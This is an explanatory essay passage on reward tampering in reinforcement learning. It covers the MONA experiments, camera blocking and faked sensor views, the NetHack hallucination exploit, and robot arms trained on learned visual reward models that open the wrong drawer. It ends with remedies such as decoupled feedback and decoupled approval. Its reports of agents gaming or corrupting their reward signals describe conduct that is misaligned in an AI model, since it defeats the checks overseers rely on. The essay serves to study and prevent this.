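*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) turned Armstrong's problem into a quantitative experiment. It used a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole in the bottom left corner, and a camera looking along the bottom row from the right. An episode ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole, or after 50 steps.

The observed reward is +1 for every box in the hole. The ideal reward, which the agent never receives, is +1 for the first box and −1 for each later one. Each step subtracts 0.01. Suppose an honest run takes 8 steps, a run that blocks the camera takes 20, and the step penalty counts towards both rewards. The totals are then as follows.

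| Run | Observed total | Ideal total |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver one box in 8 steps | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 |
| Block the camera and deliver both boxes in 20 steps | 2 − 0.20 = 1.80 | 1 − 1 − 0.20 = −0.20 |

The penalty per step is too small to discourage the agent from blocking the camera. Even if the agent needed all 50 steps to deliver both boxes, its observed total reward would be 1.50, while no run without blocking can reach 1.

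Some of the agents used value iteration, which works backwards from later rewards to earlier actions. The value of a state s at time t is

V_t(s) = max over actions a of the expected value of [r_t(s, a) + V_{t+1}(s′)],

where r_t is the reward for the action and s′ is the next state. Repeating this update M times gives an agent that looks M steps ahead. Other agents were neural networks trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm.

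### Planning one step at a time

The name MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. A MONA agent doesn't add up the rewards it expects later. It picks the action with the highest value of

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent still does things that pay off only in the future, but it does them because the overseer considers them useful.

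For Camera Dropbox, the researchers calculated the approval instead of asking a person. They found the best policy for the ideal reward, then set the approval for an action to the total reward that this policy would earn from the next state onward.

Suppose the hole is eight steps away by the intended route. A step along this route has a reward of −0.01 and leaves seven steps to go, a position valued at 1 − 0.07 = 0.93, so the step scores −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92. The first step of the blocking plan might lead away from the hole and leave nine steps to go. It would then score −0.01 + 0.91 = 0.90, so the agent chooses the step toward the hole. Neither score includes the reward for the second box, because it would come many steps later. An agent with ordinary training does include that reward, so it prefers to block the camera.

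Approval is necessary because an agent that optimized only its immediate reward would receive the same penalty of 0.01 for almost every action. It would have no reason to push a box until the box was next to the hole. When Farquhar and colleagues removed the approval, agents could solve the task only by optimizing for rewards further in the future.

With accurate approval, the one-step agent delivered a single box and left the camera alone. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, although they received the same approval. The networks trained with PPO behaved similarly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the original team's released data.

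| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the MONA agent avoided blocking the camera only because it had never discovered the trick. They took a network that already blocked the camera every time and continued its training with MONA. The network stopped blocking the camera and began to deliver one box, so the changed incentives partly explain the MONA agent's behavior.

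In another version of the experiment, blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one. Agents could then look further ahead before they began to cheat. This suggests that looking more than one step ahead can be safe when cheating takes long preparation, but the designers of a real robot would not know the length of the shortest cheating plan.

The result depends heavily on the overseer. In the main comparison, the approval came from the ideal reward itself, so the overseer knew exactly what the agent should do. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the one-step agent became less reliable at the task. Even with large errors, at least one longer horizon still gave good performance without blocking.

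Heath tested a learned overseer that used two models, one to predict the likelihood of the intended behaviour and one to predict the likelihood of cheating. Its approval was the first prediction minus the second. In the best run the agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that had learned so little could hardly carry out a long plan, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the learned overseer was safe.

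It also matters how the overseer decides what to approve. In a separate experiment on loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval for a first step on the result that a frozen language model went on to achieve, and the cheating that MONA had prevented came back. The overseer has to approve a plan based on whether it looks good, not on how well it turned out. An overseer who waited for the reward camera's reading would lose much of the benefit.

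MONA also doesn't prevent a trick that takes only one step, such as raising a sheet of paper the robot is already holding. If the paper is across the room, the robot has no reason to fetch it unless the overseer approves of the trip. The protection therefore depends on how much the robot can do in one step and what is within its reach. Another drawback is that the agent won't learn good plans that the overseer fails to recognise as good, so Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

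### Hiding a view and faking one

In Armstrong's problem and in Camera Dropbox, the reward comes from a correct count of the boxes made without the camera, which is used only to determine when to stop. Blocking the camera prevents the stop because the program treats "no box visible" as "no box there". A reader of Armstrong's 2015 post suggested ending the episode whenever something obstructs the view. This easy fix would cause some unnecessary stops, for instance when the robot's own arm passed in front of the lens.

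A camera that reads the reward from a display is even easier to protect from blocking. If something covers the display, the text reader finds no number, and the designers can count the missing reading as zero, so the agent loses reward by hiding the display.

This doesn't help against a false picture, because the reading is there and looks normal. But a false picture is much harder to produce by accident, because it has to show a suitable number, the right way up and at a legible size, whereas any opaque object can hide a display. Suppose one random movement in a thousand covers the lens, and one in a thousand of those shows the camera a high number. The agent would need a million movements on average to find the trick, or about nine hours at thirty a second. A text reader is also unlikely to give extra reward for half a digit, so the agent would probably have no partial reward to learn from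 along the way.

A reading program that gives graded scores can provide that encouragement. If a slightly better imitation of a finished job earns a slightly higher score, training can improve the imitation little by little. The evaluators of the robot hand may have had this effect, because they compared clips and could prefer the more convincing of two failures. The robot hand's behavior is also hard to classify as either hiding or faking, because hiding the gap in front of the object also made the hand appear to grasp it.

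Faking the image can also hurt the agent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent may need the camera for its own work. A false picture partly blinds the agent if one camera supplies both the reward and the agent's view, but not if the reward has its own camera. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid where an agent earns reward for diamonds that appear in a goal area. By visiting a certain square, it can add fake diamonds to what it sees, like "little pictures that the agent tapes to a portion of its camera lens". This is the closest formal description of fooling a camera with a printed image, but the example is theoretical and the researchers didn't train an agent on it.

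Agents have learned to create false views in other simulations. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, in the garden where a bucket makes every tomato look watered. Both learned to use the bucket and neglected the tomatoes. The designers had supplied the bucket, which created a perfect false view and took one step to use. An agent in *REALab* similarly ignored the apples it was meant to collect and moved the blocks that reported its reward.

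A case from the computer game NetHack is more informative because nobody had planted the fake to tempt an agent. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down in a dungeon. Dharna and colleagues recount that an agent trained by Klissarov and colleagues recorded an unprecedented 40% success rate, but the researchers then found that it was staying on the first level. It had learned to kill and eat a yellow mold, which makes the player hallucinate, so that monsters on the screen keep changing their appearance. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as reaching the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. The researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored more effectively, so stronger agents may find spoofs that weaker ones miss.

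The same collection includes a physical example that involves no camera. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best candidates, to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. They tested the candidates on real hardware and scored the measured output. One circuit got a nearly perfect score without producing a stable signal of its own. It was acting as a radio receiver and amplifying waves from nearby computers, which looked steady enough during the two-thousandths of a second that each measurement lasted.

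### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to show an agent discovering by itself that holding a printed reading in front of its reward camera raises its reward. The robot hand was simulated and used its own body instead of a print. The block-pushing agents only hid things, and the false views in the garden and in NetHack existed only in software. More recently, *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that training a real robot arm on a camera-based reward made it open the wrong drawer more often, but the camera was showing a real drawer.

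Hardly any experiment has given an agent the chance to fool a camera with a printed image, so the lack of observed cases is only weak evidence that agents wouldn't do it. The evidence for the separate parts of the spoof is much stronger. Programs that read camera images accept printed ones, and training reinforces false views once an agent has produced them. It is still unknown how often a robot with a free arm would come across a print that works, or how long that would take.

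A direct test would need a robot arm, a camera pointed at a display, and a few cards within reach, some blank and some with high or low numbers on them. An agent that learned to hold up cards regardless of what was printed on them might only be hiding the display. If it came to prefer the high numbers, and kept choosing them after someone rearranged the cards, it would have learned to use what was printed on them.

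## Robots trained on learned visual rewards

Researchers already train real robot arms on rewards from cameras, though the arms have no printed cards within reach. The camera usually films the task itself, because no display shows, for example, whether a lid is on a pot. A neural network called a *visual reward model* then computes the reward by scoring from the images how well the robot has done the task.

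Learned visual rewards are appealing because a single model might work for any task. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROBOREWARD* that without such a model, people have to score every attempt by hand or write a separate reward formula for each task, and these formulas tend to be brittle.

### From pictures to a score

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. Robometer is an adapted vision-language model that takes an instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and eight frames spread over the robot's attempt. For each frame, it estimates progress from 0 to 1 and the probability that the task is complete.

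To train the network, the researchers labeled each frame of a successful demonstration with the robot's progress through the task. They assumed progress was steady, so frame t of T got the label t/T, and the fourth of eight frames got 0.5. A failed attempt has no obvious label, because a robot may nearly finish and then drop the object. The network therefore also learned to pick the better of two videos. Each pair contrasted a success with a failure, a video that matched the instruction with a video of another task, or an ordinary video with one that ran partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

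Liang and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in scenes outside the training data. A value of 1 means perfect agreement with the true order, and 0 means none. Training on progress labels alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the data raised it further to 0.64.

A reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a robot to raise the score. In Robometer's published recipe, as Luo and colleagues describe it, the reward for each step is the progress estimate minus 1, so a progress estimate of 0.3 gives a reward of −0.7. The attempt ends as soon as the success probability exceeds 0.6. A false positive (a high score for a failed attempt) is especially rewarding under this recipe because it also ends the penalties early.

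### RoboReward

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues released two reward models called RoboReward, one with four billion parameters and one with eight billion. Both score a whole attempt from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means nothing relevant to the task changed, 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement, and 5 means the task is complete.

Public collections of robot videos consist mostly of successes, so they give a reward model few examples of failure to learn from. Lee and colleagues created failures from successful videos by changing the instruction or by cutting the video short before the robot had finished. For example, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with the instruction "clean the pot on the stove", which made the correct score 1. Without these artificial failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 points to 1.45.

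To compare reward models, the team assembled 2,831 attempts and had a person check the correct score for each. They then tested 22 models.

| Model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 1.61 |

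The general-purpose models here date from 2025, and current ones may well do better. The averages also combine widely varying results. The best model's error was 0.10 on one collection of pick-and-place videos, but 1.39 on videos of two arms handling a towel.

Lee and colleagues then trained a real arm on two tasks, using rewards from different sources. The table gives the arm's success rate over 20 trials.

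| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

With so few trials, the gap between 80% and 90% amounts to only two attempts. The larger gaps are less likely to be due to chance, and they match the benchmark's ranking. In an earlier simulated experiment, the team also found a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the robots trained on it. They concluded that testing a reward model on stored videos is a good way to predict how useful it will be.

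Some of the errors were simple. In one video, the gripper came down to the right of a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt 5 out of 5. It also gave a 5 to a robot that was still holding the monkey above the towel, and only a 2 to one that had opened the drawer. When the researchers asked the model to describe the video with the shut drawer, it described fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling the box along. Lee and colleagues suggest that it filled in a typical story from partial evidence. If so, a robot might get a full score for starting a task convincingly without finishing it.

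RoboReward has a similar weakness. Liang and colleagues found that it often gave the maximum score when a real robot arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. When they trained the arm to pick up and move objects, its success rate rose from 20% to 55% with rewards from the smaller RoboReward model and to 85% with Robometer's. On a two-stage task, the success rate stayed at 20% with RoboReward and rose to 70% with Robometer.

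### A rising score and no success

False positives can also make training fail completely. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) asked an ordinary vision-language model whether a simulated arm had fitted a nut in place, and used its yes-or-no output as the reward. Its output was often yes when the arm had only picked up the nut. During training, the predicted reward rose, but the arm never completed the task.

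*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models have the same problem, and that robots trained on scores from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro quickly find behaviours that score well without succeeding at the task.

Gumbsch and colleagues left the reward model as it was and changed the instruction it received. Their method needs a few successful demonstrations, typically three in simulation, with a label at each moment for whether the task is complete. It cuts every demonstration at every possible point, which yields many clips of unfinished work and some of finished work. A second vision-language model studies the clips that the reward model misjudged and proposes a new wording. The method keeps this wording if it improves the value of

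(share of unfinished clips scored "no") + 0.01 × (share of finished clips scored "yes").

The small weight makes avoiding false positives a hundred times more important than recognising successes. This makes sense for training because a robot can learn from a reward that misses some of its successes, but it can repeatedly aim for a false positive.

In a task where the arm had to move a can, the original wording produced a "yes" for 26.1% of unfinished clips and for every finished one. Its value was 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. The best new wording produced no false positives but recognised only 68.8% of the finished clips, for a value of about 1.007. A wording that always produced "no" would have had a value of 1.000 but taught the robot nothing. Searches sometimes got stuck on such wordings, so the researchers ran ten and kept the best result.

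The new instructions described objects in more detail and listed visible signs of success. One called a blue stick red, and the researchers think this wording worked better because it matched how the stick beside the gripper appeared to the model.

With the improved rewards, robots' success rates on a set of simulated tasks rose by up to 40%. A real arm that learned to put a lid on a pot did about as well as one trained on a hand-written test of success. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original wording.

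The false positive rate of zero was measured on the same clips that the method used to choose the wording, which makes it less impressive. Those clips all came from good demonstrations, so they show robots that haven't finished yet but none that took the wrong object or found a pose that only looks like success. Gumbsch and colleagues also warn that the wording may stop working if the lighting or camera position changes.

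Schroeder and colleagues tried to make the reward model harder to fool. Their model compares recent frames and writes out what has changed and what remains to be done before estimating progress. Its training videos included demonstrations that the researchers had disturbed or partly reversed. With this model as their only reward, robots that started with random movements learned 24 of 40 tasks, compared with fewer than ten for other reward models.

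### When success and failure rise together

Counting true successes would have revealed the problem in the nut experiment. Luo and colleagues looked for a kind of failure that such a count would miss.

In their main task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. If the arm fails at the task but pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further, the researchers count a *wrong-object failure*. In a second task, the arm has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, stands nearby.

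The reward models stayed frozen during training. Robometer received eight frames of each attempt, and its final success probability served as the reward. The researchers sorted the outcomes separately, using the simulator's record of where each drawer and cube was. For comparison, some arms trained on that record instead, with a reward based on how far they had opened the right drawer. Each training run consisted of 5,040 attempts, and each trained policy was then tested on the same 512 attempts.

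Before training, 17.2% of the arm's attempts succeeded and 14.1% were wrong-object failures. The table shows the change in each rate, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

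The last figure, +1.6, is small enough to be due to chance. With the learned rewards, the arm's success rate rose from 17% to 27%, which would probably have pleased a designer, but the arm also opened the wrong drawer far more often.

The new wrong-object failures came mostly from attempts that used to achieve nothing, so the arm had learned to open drawers but not to reliably choose the right one. Luo and colleagues tracked individual test attempts in a related study that began with a different policy. Across five training runs, 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 went from success to opening the wrong drawer.

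The researchers then ran the policies, without further training, on a physical arm in front of a matching cabinet. Each condition had 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained policies differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The exact size of the difference is uncertain, but the pattern carried over from simulation to a real cabinet. The difference in success rates is well within the range of chance, so the trials do not show which reward led to more successes.

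### Why the accuracy check missed it

Designers often test a reward model by checking how well it separates successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A perfect reward model gets 1, and one that guesses at random gets 0.5.

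On the attempts that the arm made before training, Robometer's AUROC was .850. When the only failures included were wrong-object failures, its AUROC was .539, barely better than chance.

Both figures can be right because the overall AUROC is an average over all failures. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer. The other 352 mostly got nowhere, and Robometer easily told them from successes, with an AUROC of .914. Weighting each figure by its number of failures gives

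(72 × .539 + 352 × .914) / 424 ≈ .850.

The easy cases outnumber the hard ones by almost five to one. In the study that began with a different policy, the overall AUROC was .813 even though Robometer generally scored wrong-object failures higher than successes. Of the 16 top-scoring attempts in that study, 13 had opened the wrong drawer.

To test whether the wording mattered, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with other instructions. With "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt averaged about 0.01, so Robometer detected that the arm was not picking up a cup. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while wrong-object failures, which had opened the top one, averaged only 0.60. Robometer's scores reflected the kind of action but not which drawer the instruction named.

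RoboReward did no better at this. Its larger model gave an average of 4.91 to attempts that had opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that had opened the top one, even when the instruction was to open the top one. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on more examples of the right action applied to the wrong object. That seems sensible, but RoboReward's artificial failures already included instructions that named a different object, so a few more such examples may not be enough.

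These results also qualify the correlation Lee and colleagues found between accuracy and success. More accurate reward models may train more successful robots, but neither average accuracy nor the success rate shows which failures a robot will learn to make.

### Which outcomes grow

Luo and colleagues explain the rise in wrong-object failures with a short piece of mathematics. Let p₀(τ) be the probability that the untrained policy produces a particular attempt τ, and let r(τ) be its score. Training looks for new probabilities p that raise the average score, but it usually also limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. One way to write this is to maximise

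(average score under p) − β × KL(p, p₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and β sets how heavily a change counts against the policy. The best solution is

p(τ) = p₀(τ) × e^(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every attempt becomes more or less likely according to its score.

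Suppose training is weak, so that β is large and k = 1/β is small. Then e^(kr) is close to 1 + kr. Adding up all the attempts that lead to one outcome c, such as opening the wrong drawer, gives p₀(c) × (1 + k r̄_c), where r̄_c is the average score for that outcome. Adding up every attempt gives Z ≈ 1 + k r̄, where r̄ is the average over all of them. Dividing one by the other, and ignoring terms in k², leaves

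p(c) ≈ p₀(c) × [1 + k (r̄_c − r̄)].

An outcome therefore becomes more common when its average score is above the overall average, even if success scores higher.

In the drawer task, Robometer's average score was .64 for successes, .61 for wrong-object failures and .32 for all attempts together. The remaining failures must therefore have averaged about .18. The last column applies the formula with k = 0.5.

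| Outcome | Share before training | Average score | Share after weak training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | 19.9% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | .61 | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | .18 | 64.0% |

Opening the wrong drawer scores slightly lower than success but much higher than the arm's usual behavior. An untrained robot mostly flails, which keeps the average score low, so almost any purposeful action scores above it.

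Scores vary among attempts with the same outcome, and strong training favours the outcome with the most attempts at the very top of the score range. If every attempt with the same outcome had the same score, wrong-object failures would stop growing once the overall average reached .61, and would then give way to successes. Luo and colleagues saw the effect of this variation in a restricted experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random numbers that steered the arm. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

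The formula only reweights what the robot already does. Full training can also create new behaviour, so the formula predicts the direction of change more reliably than its size. With k set to match the actual rise in Robometer's score, the full formula predicted a 7.2-point increase in wrong-object failures in the drawer task. The measured increase over eight training runs was 10.2 points.

### A prediction about cubes

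In the two drawer studies that used Robometer's success probability as the reward, the researchers applied the rule only after training. The stacking task was a stricter test because they fixed their predictions before training.

In this task, the untrained policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so an attempt that stacked the decoy usually took the place of one that would have stacked the target. The decoy's score therefore has to beat the average score of correct stacks, not the average of all attempts.

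Robometer happened to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of two positions, whichever cube that was. When the target was in the first position and a near-red decoy was in the second, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training on Robometer's scores would make wrong stacks more common. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on true success eliminated them.

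The team then swapped the cubes. Wrong stacks now averaged .52 and correct ones .73, so the rule predicted no increase, and training on Robometer reduced wrong stacks from 18% to zero. In a third arrangement, the target was back in the first position but the decoy was sometimes blue. Robometer distinguished the blue cube from the target more clearly. Because the policy favored the same position with either decoy, the researchers predicted that the clear cases would outweigh the unclear ones. Wrong stacks again fell from 18% to zero. Success rose to 88% in the second arrangement and 84% in the third.

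A designer who tried only one of the arrangements could have concluded that Robometer was either an excellent or a terrible reward model for stacking, depending on which arrangement they tried.

The refinement is also the weakest part of the rule, because someone has to work out which attempts compete. After the swap, wrong stacks still scored above the average of *all* attempts (.52 against .34), so the simpler comparison would have wrongly predicted an increase. If the researchers had chosen the competing group after seeing the results, the theory would deserve much less credit.

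### A check before training

The rule needs only attempts by the untrained policy, so designers can use it before they commit to a reward model. They run the policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score them all with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they are compared with, training will probably make those failures more common.

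Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 attempts for the check, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. It gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. The check doesn't require a simulator, because a person can label a few hundred videos instead. On the videos of the real arm before training, Robometer's average score was .59 for wrong-object failures, .34 for successes and .10 for all trials, so the check would have given a warning there too.

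Nine studies of two tasks are limited evidence, however. The check also covers only failures that someone has defined and that the untrained robot already makes. A trick that occurs once in a million movements will almost certainly not appear in 512 attempts. Designers who suspect a particular trick could stage it themselves and check what reward it gets.

### Putting the other objects back

When the check gives a warning, some obvious remedies don't work. Training more gently only slows the growth of wrong-object failures. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" makes matters worse, because Robometer's scores barely depend on which drawer the instruction names. Luo and colleagues also tried withholding the reward whenever a drawer other than the middle one moved by more than 1 mm. But the untrained arm had moved another drawer at least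 that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and training under this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

Their own repair changes the pictures. After each attempt, the program loads the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames and puts every object that the instruction does not name back where it started, leaving the robot and the named object where they are. Then it redraws the frames and gives them to Robometer with the same instruction. If the arm opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new pictures show the upper drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still shut, so there is no progress to reward.

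On the untrained arm's attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from .61 to .19, below the new overall average of .27. Successes scored .61, almost as high as before. The check therefore gave no warning, and the training results agreed with it. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong before, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared. On the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the ordinary pictures.

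Redrawing the pictures without moving the objects back did not help. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures rose from 72 to 133 out of 512, so the improvement came from moving them back, not from how the new pictures looked.

The repair works only for training in a simulator, because nobody can refilm a real attempt with one drawer closed. A simulator that can move the drawers back also tracks which drawer is open, so designers could often reward true completion directly, and in this experiment that worked just as well as the repair. The repair is more useful when designers have many tasks and don't want to write a success test for each, though they still have to specify which objects each instruction names.

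### A real scene and a false score

Opening the wrong drawer and holding up a printed image have much the same effect on the learning algorithm. In both cases, the observed reward is high although the true reward is low, and training makes the behaviour more common. The formal model of corrupt rewards covers both because it does not specify the cause of the error.

The causes are different, though, and so are the remedies. With a printed 1 in front of the camera, the text reader reads the picture correctly, but the picture shows the paper instead of the display, so a more accurate text reader wouldn't help. In the drawer task, the picture shows the real cabinet with the wrong drawer open, and the reward model misjudges it. Solving that problem takes a more accurate reward model, because the picture is genuine and would pass both a liveness detector and a check of the camera's signature.

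The two errors also differ in how easily a robot comes across them. The untrained arm already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of its attempts, so training had plenty of examples to reinforce from the start. A robot is far less likely to hold a legible number in front of a lens by accident. A robot with a visual reward model could still have both problems, since written labels can mislead vision-language models about a scene in plain view.

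Luo and colleagues did not test their repair on printed images, but its design suggests that it would work on them in a simulator. A card is an object the instruction does not name, so the program would put it back on the table before redrawing the frames, which would remove the false reading. Because the repair leaves the robot where it is, it would not have caught the simulated hand that placed itself between the camera and the object.

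## Checking the reading against other evidence

Outside a simulator, nobody can put the card back on the table before the reward model receives the picture. But designers can check the reading against evidence unaffected by the card, such as a second sensor, a person's judgement, or information that the robot receives later and somewhere else.

Everitt and colleagues traced the failures in their formal model to a lack of other evidence to check the reward reading against. An ordinary agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state.

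### Learning about one situation from another

With decoupled feedback, an agent in state s receives a reading R̂_s(s′) about a state s′, which may differ from s. Some readings may be blank because information about s′ doesn't reach every state. An ordinary agent is the special case where every reading is blank except the one about its own state.

Some existing methods work this way. A person may occasionally evaluate one situation carefully while the agent is in another. An agent may also watch an expert, whose choice between actions indicates which of the resulting states is better.

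The smallest example in the paper has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. In both states, a decoupled agent reads that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If either reward were different, the readings in both states would be wrong and both states would be corrupt, so the agent can be certain that the true rewards are 0 and 1.

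An ordinary agent reads 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, and learns much less. The true rewards may be 0 and 1, but they may also be 0 and 0 if the second state is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if the first is. The agent can rule out only the case where both readings are wrong.

Two views were enough here because they agreed. If they had disagreed, the agent would have known that one state was corrupt but not which. Theorem 19 in the paper covers the general case, in which at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn every true reward if it can view each state either from one state that it knows to be safe or from more than 2q states. With 2q + 1 views, at most q are wrong, so at least q + 1 are right and agree with each other, and a majority vote gives the true reward. The vote therefore requires three views for one corrupt state and five for two.

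The robot at the workbench has three states. Suppose its owners know the value of each state and, at each step, show their rating of one state on a display that the camera reads. While a paper with a 1 on it covers the lens, the camera reads the 1 instead of the rating.

| Where the robot is | Reading about "task done" | Reading about "half done" | Reading about "paper before the lens" |
|---|---|---|---|
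| Task done | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Half done | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Paper before the lens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

An ordinary robot would get only the three readings about its own position, 0.8, 0.4 and 1, and would choose the paper. The decoupled robot rejects the false reading because more of its readings contradict it.

The theorem promises that this takes a finite time on average, but not a short one. In the proof, the agent wanders at random until it has received every reading from every state. With S states, A actions and an expected journey of at most D steps between any two states, the upper limit is

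4 × D × A^(2D) × S³

steps. For the workbench, where D is 1, that is 972 steps. With three actions and a D of 10, the factor A^(2D) alone is about 3.5 billion. A sensible agent would explore far more efficiently, but the theorem doesn't cover that. Once the agent knows the true rewards, an agent that maximises expected true reward does well in the long run. Its average regret per step falls to zero, whereas without decoupled feedback it could lose 0.9 per step forever.

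The guarantee fails when one act corrupts every view. Suppose the robot tapes the paper over the lens. The paper stays there whatever the robot does next, so the model must include a taped and an untaped version of each situation. Three situations then make six states, three of them corrupt. The robot would need more than six views of each state, but only six exist. One safe state would solve the problem, such as a laboratory with its own instrument that the robot cannot reach. Without such a limit on corruption, the No Free Lunch theorem applies again, because the agent cannot distinguish a world with no false readings from one where all the readings are false in a consistent way.

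Everitt and colleagues think the limit is natural for faulty sensors, because a sensor fault depends on where the agent is, not on which state the reading describes. It is less natural for a human judge's mistakes, because an owner who wrongly believes that a badly glued chair is finished will give the same wrong verdict wherever the robot is.

### Rewards stored in blocks

*REALab* makes it possible to test such ideas on agents that can interfere with their feedback. The simulation has no separate reward channel. Every number the agent learns from is stored as the distance, along one axis, between two blocks on the floor, a base block and an offset block. To record a new value, the software moves the offset block to the correct distance from the base block's original position, but the agent's reading depends on where the base block is now.

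Suppose the base block starts at position 0 and the software puts the offset block at 3, so the agent reads 3. If the agent pushes the offset block to 20, it reads 20 once before the software puts the block back. If it pushes the base block to −20, it reads 23, and every later reading is also 20 too high. Pushing the base block is like taping a paper in front of a lens instead of briefly holding it there.

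In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple is worth 10. The large apple is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. As described earlier, the agent with ordinary rewards went for the blocks instead.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tested a remedy on this task. As in the later MONA method, the agent maximises an overseer's approval score without planning ahead, but it can still use one-step tricks, such as raising a paper it already holds. Decoupled approval addresses these tricks by scoring a different action from the one the agent takes.

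At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to score the other. The score comes back through the channel that the agent can corrupt, and the learning algorithm uses it to adjust only the probability of the scored action. If the agent holds up the printed image, it may corrupt the score that arrives, but that score is usually for a different action.

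Suppose the robot can either work, which the overseer scores at 1, or raise the paper, which the overseer scores at 0. Raising the paper also adds 10 to the score the robot receives. The robot currently does each half the time.

| Method | Average score credited to "work" | Average score credited to "raise the paper" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

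With decoupled approval, the printed image is up half the time, whichever action the question is about. It therefore adds 5 to both actions' averages, and working still averages 1 more than the other action.

The proof for policy-gradient methods follows the same reasoning. Let δ(k) be the overseer's true score for the queried action k, c the amount that tampering adds, and g(k) the change in the network that would make k more likely. The average update is

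E[(δ(k) + c) × g(k)] = E[δ(k) × g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)].

The last term splits into two averages because the agent draws the two actions independently. E[g(k)] is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1. Only the term with the true scores remains.

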